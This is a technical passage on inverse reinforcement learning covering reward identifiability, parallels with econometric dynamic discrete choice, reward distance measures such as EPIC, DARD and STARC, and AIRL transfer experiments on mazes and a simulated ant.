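Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward on states and actions that produces a given soft-optimal policy. Starting from τ log π = Q − V, substitute the definition of Q and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The function v can be chosen freely. Each choice gives exactly one reward, and v is that reward's soft value function. Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward.

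With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy's probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent equations and leave n degrees of freedom. On MacGlashan and Littman's 30-by-30 grid with four moves, that would be 3,600 unknowns and 2,700 equations, leaving 900 degrees of freedom however long the agent was observed. Cao and colleagues attribute this to Q, the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. The policy shows how these sums compare across actions, but not how much of each is immediate reward.

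Suppose the agent in the two-action example spends one further step in X or Y before the episode ends, with γ = 0.9. A reward function can now assign reward to taking a, to being in X, or to both. In the table, taking b and being in Y give zero reward. The last column shows the soft-optimal policy if a and b swap destinations.

| Reward for taking a | Reward for being in X | Chance of a in the source | Chance of a after the swap |
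|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 1.11 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| −0.8 | 2 | 73.1% | 6.9% |

All four rewards explain the demonstrations perfectly. After the swap their predictions run from "usually a" to "hardly ever a".

This is consistent with the claim that potential shaping is harmless under new dynamics, even though v enters the formula much as Φ does. A shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it changes when a leads to a different state. In Cao and colleagues' formula, v is averaged using the source transition probabilities and the result is assigned to the action, so it stays the same after the swap.

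Adding structure to the problem can let the behaviour determine the reward. Kim and colleagues study experts in environments with deterministic transitions, a single start state, a fixed, known number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. They call a reward weakly identifiable if the behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant, and strongly identifiable if it determines the reward of every state and action, up to a constant.

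Weak identifiability always holds in their setting, because the log-probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus a constant. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, strong identifiability holds for long enough tasks exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its loops have no common divisor above 1. A single state in which the agent can stay put is enough to make the environment aperiodic. Cao and colleagues give a simple example of how identifiability fails in a periodic environment. If the agent must alternate between two groups of states, adding c to every reward in the first group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the second does not change its behaviour.

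The extra information comes from the deadline. On the last step the expert has no future to plan for, so its choices reflect only immediate rewards. How its policy changes as the deadline approaches helps to determine the rest of the reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value should build a maze in which a mouse can stand still. That is sensible, but the theorem also requires the mouse to plan for a fixed number of steps known to the experimenter, and I doubt that a mouse plans this way.

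Even weak identifiability can fail when the environment is random. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent can't affect how often it reaches that state, so it acts at random, just as it would under a constant reward.

Observing the same expert in a second environment can also determine v, under conditions that relate to transfer. A noiseless expert leaves the reward much less determined, since its policy shows only which action is best, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. A reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other action will always explain such a policy, since no policy can earn more than zero.

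### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether the ambiguity matters for a particular use. Describe the source of data as a function f, so that a true reward R* produces the data f(R*). With unlimited data, a reasonable learner ends up with some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*), but nothing in the data says which one. Describe the intended use as another function g, such as "compute an optimal policy in this environment". The learned reward is good enough if g(R′) = g(R*). The data therefore suffice for the use if

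f(R′) = f(R*) always implies g(R′) = g(R*).

A soft-optimal policy at a known temperature determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. These two transformations give a precise meaning to the phrase "up to differences that do not matter for the intended use" in the reward-recovery criterion. Neither changes the optimal policies in the source environment, so whichever reward the algorithm returns can be used to find an optimal policy there. Redistribution can change which policies are optimal under new dynamics, so it must be ruled out when the reward will be used to find a policy for them. Measuring how much the expert values X compared with taking a requires ruling out shaping as well.

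If two rewards give the same object, they also give the same result for anything calculated from that object. Redistribution leaves the Q-function unchanged, so a method that works from Q-values, or from a policy derived from them, can't distinguish the original reward from the redistributed one without further assumptions, even with a better optimiser or a larger network.

Other kinds of data can determine the reward more precisely. Suppose a person repeatedly compares short stretches of behaviour and prefers each with a probability that depends on the exponential of its total reward. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, provided the noise level is known. How often the person makes mistakes shows how much the total rewards differ, as the expert's mistakes do in the two-action example. Without noise,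 the comparisons would give only an ordering, which in some environments is not enough to find an optimal policy.

These results assume unlimited data and an expert whose behaviour exactly fits the model. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or soft-optimal. If the learner must also infer how the expert errs, there is another ambiguity, because the same behaviour could reflect unusual goals or poor choices.

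### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person or firm picks one of several actions each period, taking account of the future. The chooser's payoff is a function of the state plus a random shock that the researcher can't observe. If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, as is usually assumed, the choice probabilities are those of a soft-optimal policy, and recovering the payoffs is inverse reinforcement learning.

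Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't determine the payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what else a researcher has to fix, namely the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the current and future payoffs of one reference action. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data. But any way of fixing these quantities fits equally well, so the data can't show that a researcher has fixed them wrongly.

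In particular, the data can't be used to distinguish a person who plans ahead from one who ignores the future, a point Magnac and Thesmar credit to Manski. For example, under the log-policy reward, a far-sighted expert's choices are those of someone with a discount factor of zero who likes each action in proportion to the logarithm of how often she takes it. Researchers are still studying which extra assumptions would determine the discount factor, for instance in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025).

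A common fix is to set the reference action's payoff to zero in every state. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that this is harmless in a static model but not in a dynamic one. A firm's payoff from staying out of a market, for example, affects the value of every action that might lead it to leave later.

Economists usually want the payoffs in order to predict what people would do under a different policy, which they call a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, asked which of these predictions come out the same whichever payoffs one picks. They write the payoffs of action a in all states as

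πₐ = Aₐπ_J + bₐ, with Aₐ = (I − γFₐ)(I − γF_J)⁻¹.

Here π stands for payoffs, not a policy, J is the reference action, and F is the transition matrix for each action. The term bₐ depends only on observed choices and transitions. The only unknown is π_J, which has one entry per state, the same n free numbers that Cao and colleagues found. A counterfactual prediction is safe if it doesn't depend on π_J, and the researcher can check this from the transition probabilities without knowing the payoffs.

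- Adding an amount fixed in advance to a payoff, such as a cash subsidy, gives a safe prediction of behaviour.
- So does removing an action, although further conditions apply if some states disappear with it.
- Changing payoffs by a percentage is safe only under restrictive conditions.
- Changing the transition probabilities is generally not safe.

Under all four rewards in the last table, a subsidy of 0.5 for action a raises the gap between a and b from 1 to 1.5, so the predicted probability of choosing a is 81.8%. Doubling the reward for a instead gives 88.1%, 82.5%, 73.1% and 55.0%, because the four rewards assign different values to a.

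Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much this can matter by simulating a market that firms enter and leave. If the researcher wrongly sets the firms' fixed costs to zero, staying in the market looks very profitable. To fit the observed choices, the researcher must then estimate inflated entry costs and scrap values, the amounts firms recover when they leave. The resulting model matches past behaviour as well as the true model does. But when the government pays a percentage of entry costs, it overestimates how many firms will enter and leave, because a percentage of an inflated cost is a larger subsidy. Setting scrap values to zero instead can even make the model predict a change in the wrong direction.

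Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on American farmland. An earlier model by Scott described field owners who decide each year whether to plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of land, which they treated as a measure of the owners' value function, the v that choices alone can't reveal. The prices led them to reject Scott's assumption. Yet the old and new models predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns. For an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertiliser, they predicted changes in opposite directions.

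Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make more predictions definite. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published counterfactuals that change the transition probabilities have a definite answer under the parametric models used in those studies. In IRL, features that describe only outcomes help in the same way by ruling out the action-based reward, but the demonstrations can't show whether those are the right features.

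Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that predicting changes in people's welfare requires stronger conditions than predicting their behaviour. An economist can therefore know exactly how farmers would respond to a policy and still not know how much better or worse off it would leave them.

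## Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one

An experimenter who knows the true reward can compare the learned reward with it directly, without comparing behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, considers distances between rewards particularly suitable in this situation because computing them doesn't require training a policy. Choosing the distance is difficult, because subtracting one reward from the other may give a number that has little to do with what happens when somebody uses the learned reward.

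### One posterior, two losses

Ramachandran and Amir start from a posterior over rewards and define a separate loss for each of their two tasks. When the aim is to learn the reward, the loss is the distance between the true reward R and the estimate R̂, added up over the states:

linear loss = Σ |R(s) − R̂(s)|  and  squared loss = Σ (R(s) − R̂(s))².

The posterior median has the lowest expected linear loss, and the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared loss.

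When the aim is apprenticeship learning, the estimate is a policy π, and the loss is

policy loss = ‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖,

where V*(R) lists the best achievable return from each state under R, and V^π(R) lists the returns of π. This is expected value difference (EVD) computed state by state. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected policy loss. For a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Averaging the return over the posterior therefore gives the same result as computing it once with the average reward, and the best policy for the average reward is also best on average.

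The posterior mean therefore serves both tasks, but the two losses can still rank a set of learned rewards differently. Ramachandran and Amir measured both losses on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. Their method beat Ng and Russell's on both, so the losses ranked the two methods the same way in this experiment.

### Accurate weights and poor policies

Four years later, a conflict appeared in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011), which compared IRL algorithms on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. In one set, each grid had 24 by 24 cells, divided into 36 square regions. The true reward had one weight per region, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Each algorithm learned from ten expert trajectories of 50 steps, and Choi and Kim averaged the results over ten such training sets.

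The table shows the length of the difference between the true and learned weight vectors and the value lost by optimising the learned reward. "Most probable" means the reward with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

| Method | Prior on the weights | Weight error | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Bayesian IRL, posterior mean | Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
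| Bayesian IRL, most probable | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Bayesian IRL, posterior mean | uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Bayesian IRL, most probable | uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |

Maximum margin planning had about one-seventh the weight error of maximum entropy IRL but lost more than thirty times as much value. Choi and Kim attribute maximum margin planning's poor policies to the small training set.

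A low weight error here partly reflects the prior. The true weights were drawn from the Gaussian prior, so the algorithms that used it started with the correct assumption that most weights were close to zero. Switching the most-probable estimate from the uniform prior to the Gaussian one cut its weight error from 4.45 to 0.83 but slightly increased its value loss. Setting all 36 weights to zero, without using the demonstrations, would give a weight error of about 1.9, well below that of maximum entropy IRL, even though every policy is optimal under an all-zero reward.

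Weight error also depends on scale. Multiplying the true weights by 4.2 would give an error of about 6, close to maximum entropy IRL's 6.05, with no loss of value. The table doesn't show how much of the 6.05 is harmless scaling and how much is error about which regions are better.

### An average reward that picks the wrong action

Choi and Kim also built a small example in which the posterior mean leads to a wrong action. Five states, s₁ to s₅, form a chain. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action a₂ always goes to s₁. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in between, so the best policy is to take a₁ in every state to reach s₅.

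The learner is given the optimal action in every state and the three rewards that are zero, so it has to estimate only R(s₁) and R(s₅), both between 0 and 1. Choi and Kim used Gaussian priors centred on the true values, with a variance of 1. The most probable reward led to the right policy, but the posterior mean led to a₂ in s₁, which keeps the agent in s₁ collecting the small reward for ever. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean also gave the wrong action in s₂.

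If a move off either end of the chain leaves the agent where it is, a₁ is the better action in s₁ only while R(s₁) is below about 0.26 times R(s₅). The true ratio is 0.1. The priors peak at the true values, but they are wide compared with the allowed range of 0 to 1. Restricted to that range, they have means of about 0.47 and 0.54, a ratio of nearly 0.9, and five observed actions are too few to bring the ratio of the average rewards below 0.26.

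Because Ng and Russell's condition is linear, averaging rewards that make a policy optimal gives another reward that makes it optimal. The posterior mean can therefore fail to make the expert's policy optimal only if the posterior gives some probability to rewards under which the expert's actions were mistakes. Choi and Kim conclude that the most probable reward is the better estimate. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds, because if the posterior is right, a₂ is the better choice on average. But the example shows that when the posterior is this vague, its mean can favor a different action from the one the expert was seen to take.

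### Why raw distance misleads

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures of a learned reward from weak to strong. A weak measure requires only that the learned reward has the right best action, while a strong one, such as the distance between the two rewards, requires the whole structure to match. That ordering makes sense for perfect scores, since a reward at distance zero from the true one also has the right best action. It breaks down for imperfect scores, as the two-action example shows. The true reward for reaching X is 1, so the raw distances are:

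- 9 for "large", which assigns 10;
- 0.99 for "small", which assigns 0.01;
- 1.01 for "reversed", which assigns −0.01.

By this measure, "large" is by far the worst of the three, although a planner that optimises it loses nothing. "Small" and "reversed" score almost the same and are only 0.02 apart, yet they favour opposite outcomes. Arora and Doshi rejected raw distance for similar reasons, and Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) add in *STARC* that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

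A better distance first removes differences that don't matter, such as scaling and potential shaping. The result is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that, unlike an ordinary distance, a pseudometric can be zero between two rewards that differ numerically.

### EPIC

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. They believed it was the first way to evaluate a reward quantitatively without training a policy. Computing the distance takes three steps.

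1. Replace each reward R by a canonical version,

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where the expectation draws the action A and the states S and S′ independently from fixed distributions.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.
3. Report the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

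The canonical version cancels potential shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′) and for leaving s by Φ(s). The formula combines these averages so that their changes cancel the added term. Positive scaling and constant shifts do not change the correlation, so two rewards that differ only in these three ways have an EPIC distance of zero.

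Gleave and colleagues motivate EPIC with the example of an agent that can reach A, B or C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. It goes to A, so EVD is zero, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the user's last choice. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1, the correlation and the EPIC distance are both 0.5.

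Another of their examples is a pair of rewards on a 3-by-3 grid that share an optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. One puts a penalty of 4 next to the direct route, so if the agent sometimes slips, the best plan under that reward is to take a safer route with a penalty of 1. Optimising the rewards on the non-slippery grid would make them look equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

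The distance also limits how much an optimal planner can lose. If π is optimal for the true reward R and π̂ is optimal for the learned one, then

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two policies. At every time step, no transition may be more than K times as likely under either policy as under the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any transition probabilities that meet this condition, including those of environments the researcher has never tried.

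In a 30-by-30 grid with four moves, K can be as high as 3.24 million if the coverage is spread evenly over every combination of state, action and next state. For a reward of roughly equal size everywhere, the bound is then lower than the largest possible loss only if the EPIC distance is below about one in 26 million. Limiting the coverage to transitions that can happen reduces K to at most 3,600 when moves always succeed, and raises the threshold to about one in 29,000. But the guarantee then no longer covers new dynamics, because a newly possible transition has no coverage and so no finite K exists.

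### DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical reward averages over independently drawn pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. This is a problem for learned rewards. Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The value a learned reward assigns to this transition is arbitrary, because nothing like it occurred in training.

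Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the same structure but draws next states from a model of the environment's transitions, so it evaluates rewards mostly on transitions that could happen. Like EPIC, it ignores shaping and scaling.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. They compared several rewards with the true one, then trained a policy on each and measured its true return. These are some of the results when random actions supplied the coverage:

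| Reward | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible transitions, noise elsewhere | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Measured by EPIC, the reward learned from preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although the policy trained on the preference-based reward earned less than half as much. DARD distances ranked the two correctly, but only by a small margin. When an expert's transitions were used as the coverage distribution, the DARD distances for the same two rewards rose to 0.184 and 0.251, so DARD values are comparable only within one coverage distribution.

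DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay about the same after training, an assumption Wulfe and colleagues consider realistic for many physical settings. It also works badly where all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, for example when a robot moves towards a goal in tiny time steps. The differences it compares are then so small that noise in the learned reward can hide them.

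### STARC

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes differences due to redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. Skalse and colleagues therefore proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances for a given environment. A STARC distance is also computed in three steps.

1. Replace each reward by a version in which shaping and redistribution make no difference. One choice is

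   c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

   where the environment's own transition probabilities supply the next state S′, and V^π is the value under R of any fixed policy π, such as the random one.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale makes no difference either.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards.

The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. This is a much stricter condition than sharing an optimal policy. In the earlier three-action variant of the running example, the EVD was zero although the learned reward assigned 0.99 to a disaster whose true reward was −100. The STARC distance in that example is 0.86 if we use the random policy in step 1 and halve the distance so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

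STARC distances limit the loss from above and below. Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × STARC distance,

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. This covers any pair of policies, so it also applies to a learner that stops before it reaches the optimum, provided that its return under the learned reward hasn't fallen. The lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant L, and says that some pair of policies really does lose at least that much. Skalse and colleagues prove that any distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

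EPIC has no such lower bound, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledged. Its upper bound is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the size of the reward and not on how much return can vary between policies. In the two-action example, suppose the true reward also gives 1,000 for reaching X by action b, which is impossible. Suppose the learned reward includes the same 1,000 but gives −1 for reaching X by action a. The two rewards now make opposite actions optimal, but with even coverage their EPIC distance is about 0.001, because the 1,000 they share is so much larger than the rewards on which they differ.

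Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances track actual losses by generating random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions and comparing 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. The test suits STARC because it measures the loss in the same environment whose transition probabilities STARC uses. Random rewards also may not resemble the errors of a learning algorithm. In one case, keeping EPIC's canonical step but changing how it measures size and distance reduced its correlation to 0.052.

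Estimates of the distance are less reliable in large environments. On a simulated arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of it, for which the correct distance is zero. Sampling gave an estimate of 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order, and they argue that this is enough for ranking, but someone with a single learned reward couldn't use such an estimate to judge whether it is close to the true one.

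### How EPIC and STARC treat the action-based reward

The next table applies the distances to the running example. The raw distance counts only the transitions that can happen. "EPIC, all" covers the four combinations of action and outcome equally, including the two that are impossible in the source environment. "EPIC, possible" covers only action a leading to X and action b leading to Y. The STARC distances again run from 0 to 1. "After the swap" means a and b have exchanged destinations.

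| Candidate | Raw | EPIC, all | EPIC, possible | STARC, source | STARC, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action-based | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EPIC and STARC disagree about the action-based reward if the coverage includes transitions that the source environment rules out. On those transitions the true reward pays for reaching X by b and the action-based reward doesn't, so the correlation over all four transitions is zero. If the coverage comes from the source environment alone, both distances are zero and neither gives any warning. (Skalse and colleagues define EPIC more strictly than its inventors did, with independent draws in the second step as well as the first. Under that definition the impossible transitions always count.)

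The two distances differ because they are meant to predict different things. In the source environment, a planner loses nothing by optimizing the action-based reward, and STARC correctly reflects this. After the swap, the same reward leads to the worst possible policy, and STARC reflects that too if the evaluator supplies the new transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this dependence as a serious limitation, since an evaluator can use the dynamics of whichever environment the reward is meant for. That works only if the evaluator knows the environment or can sample from it. EPIC with broad coverage detects the problem without that knowledge, but it would give the same distance of 0.71 to a reward that would be used only in the source environment.

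All the standardised distances ignore the strength of the preference. "Large" and "small" both get a perfect score, although "large" made the worst predictions of the noisy expert's choices. Ignoring strength is appropriate if a planner will maximise the reward, but predicting a person's mistakes or measuring how much she cares about X depends on the scale that these distances remove.

### Small errors on the data, large losses after optimisation

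A researcher could avoid canonical forms by comparing the learned reward with the true one on a test set of transitions. Skalse and colleagues object that this shows accuracy only on the test set's distribution, and that optimising the learned reward takes the agent outside that distribution.

In the three-action example, if the learned reward puts the disaster at 1.01, just above X, a planner loses 101. Yet if only one test transition in 10,000 involves action c, which leads to the disaster, and the other rewards are correct, the average error is about 0.01. Making c rarer in the test set can bring the average error arbitrarily close to zero without changing the loss.

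A bound on the average error also bounds a planner's loss if the data cover every transition. When each transition makes up at least a share d of the data and the average error is ε, no single error can exceed ε/d, so a planner loses at most 2ε/(d(1 − γ)), or 2ε/d in a one-step problem. With d at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 0.0101, the one-step bound is 202, which is too loose to be useful. For a useful bound, the average error has to be small compared with the share of the rarest transition, and large environments have very rare transitions.

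Expert demonstrations provide especially poor coverage for this purpose, because a good expert avoids the outcomes where an error would do the most harm. At temperature 1, the soft-optimal expert would choose c with probability about 10⁻⁴⁴.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a reward they designed to make their own distance fail. In a simulated maze, an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. The "mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares it with two learned rewards under three kinds of coverage.

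| Reward | EPIC, random actions | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Measured on the expert's transitions, the mirage reward is almost indistinguishable from the true one, and measured on transitions from random actions, it still appears closer to the true reward than either learned reward does. Yet a policy trained on it does far worse than policies trained on the other rewards. Only the mixture of expert and random actions reveals the problem, because the expert's actions often take the agent round the wall and the random ones then take it off the route to the goal.

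For the two learned rewards, low distances went with good returns, even in a second maze with the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad but plausible coverage, such as the mixture. They add that any method that tests a reward without looking inside it, including training a policy, gives information only about the transitions it visits. Unlike Gleave and colleagues, who knew that the mirage was there, a researcher with a learned reward doesn't know where its errors are.

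## Experiments in which good imitators learned rewards that failed

Errors in a learned reward often appear only when someone uses it in a changed environment. In the two-action example, suppose a and b swap destinations, so that a now leads to Y and b leads to X. The expert still wants X, so it now chooses b 73.1% of the time and still earns 0.731. The cloned policy still chooses a 73.1% of the time, so it reaches X only 26.9% of the time and earns 0.269.

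The table adds the five candidate rewards. Expected value difference (EVD) again uses a deterministic planner, and the last column gives the true return of the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1.

| Source of the policy | EVD before the swap | EVD after the swap | Return of soft policy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | none | none | 0.269 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0.731 |
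| Large | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Small | 0 | 0 | 0.502 |
| Reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.498 |
| Action-based | 0 | 1 | 0.269 |

The action-based reward had the best possible likelihood and EVD in the source environment, but it now has the worst possible EVD. Optimising it gives a worse result than copying the expert's old actions, because the planner always takes action a and earns nothing, whereas the cloned policy reaches X when it makes one of the expert's mistakes.

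New demonstrations from the target environment would reveal the problem, because their expected negative log-likelihood under the action-based reward is 1.04 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. But anyone who can record the expert there could learn from those recordings directly and would have less need for a reward that transfers.

Several groups have run the same kind of test on simulated mazes and robots. They learn a reward in one environment, freeze it, and train a new policy on it in either the same environment or a changed one.

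### How adversarial IRL separates the reward from the shaping

The best-known of these tests come from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator as GAIL does, but builds the discriminator so that a reward is left over at the end:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)).

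Here π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm knows, and f is a neural network's score for the transition. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train D to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, which adjusts f.
3. Set the learner's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward, and go back to step 1.

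The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so step 4 maximises the total of f plus a bonus for randomness. The solution is the soft-optimal policy for f at temperature 1.

As in GAIL, D is ½ everywhere once the learner matches the expert. But AIRL's D is ½ only if exp f equals π(a|s), so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For the two-action expert, f is −0.313 for a and −1.313 for b.

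That is still the log-policy reward, which gives back the old policy under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues recognise this. They call such a reward "entangled" with the training environment, because it scores each action by what the best policy would do there. Their remedy is to split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. After training, the user throws h away and keeps g as the reward.

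The split works only if g doesn't take the action as an input. If it does, g may equal f while h stays at zero, and nothing in the demonstrations prevents this. If g depends only on the state, it can't directly reward one action over another in the same state, so any difference between the actions has to come from the states they lead to.

The two-action example shows this when the agent spends one more step in X or Y before the episode ends and γ = 0.9. In the start state, f must be 1 higher for a than for b. Since g(start) and h(start) are the same for both actions, γh(X) must be 1 higher than γh(Y), so h(X) is 1.11 higher than h(Y). The agent has no choice in X or Y, so the log-probability of its action there is zero, and if h is zero at the end of the episode, g must equal h in both states. The learned reward g is therefore 1.11 higher in X than in Y.

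The four rewards described earlier all fitted this expert perfectly, but their predicted probabilities of action a after a swap ranged from 73.1% down to 6.9%. AIRL with a state-only reward picks the one that predicts 26.9%, which is right if the expert cares only about where it ends up. An expert who simply likes taking a would have produced the same demonstrations, and the state-only reward would then be wrong. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward works under all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the source environment meets a further condition, but the demonstrations aren't enough to establish that the true reward is state-only.

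*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) limits the shaping in another way. It lets the reward depend on the action but ties the shaping term h to empowerment, a measure of how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens next.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first checked the recovered reward directly in random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, but recovered a shaped version when the learned reward could also depend on the action.

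Fu and colleagues then ran two transfer tests. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right in the test environment. The second test uses the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forwards. In the test environment, they shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the original gait no longer worked.

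For AIRL, they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the test environment. For GAIL, they ran the trained policy in the test environment unchanged, because GAIL's final discriminator is useless as a reward. The table also shows scores from a separate set of ordinary imitation tasks, in which nothing changed between training and testing. All scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

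| Method | Ant, imitation | Half-cheetah, imitation | Maze, wall moved | Ant, legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1,358.7 | 1,642.8 | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | 1,238.6 | 1,839.8 | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089.3 | 891.9 | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 1,811.2 | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Random policy | −108.1 | −988.4 | not reported | not reported |

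GAIL and state-action AIRL perform similarly on the imitation tasks. On the normalised scale, GAIL scores 0.89 on the ant and 0.94 on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and state-action AIRL scores 0.82 and 1.01. Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible.

The state-only version was the weakest imitator of the three on both tasks, with normalised scores of 0.73 and 0.67, but it was the only one that worked after the change. Anyone who chose between the two versions of AIRL by imitation score would have picked the reward that failed to transfer. Fu and colleagues used the state-action version for their imitation benchmarks because they weren't concerned with transfer there. They don't explain why the state-only version fell so far behind on the half-cheetah. One possible reason is that a state-only reward can't penalise the agent for effort, so it can't represent every true reward.

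In the maze, a new policy trained on the state-action reward did about as well as GAIL's old policy transferred unchanged (−31.2 and −29.9). The theory predicts this result for a log-policy reward, and the new agent tried to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

Training with the state-only reward gave almost the same score in the maze as training with the true reward. On the disabled ant it gave 130.3, about 41% of the score the same optimiser reached with the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe their transferred behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze but is generous for the ant. The ant result is still impressive, because none of the alternatives produced forward movement, while this ant learned a gait that was not in any demonstration, turning to face the direction of travel and crawling on its hind legs.

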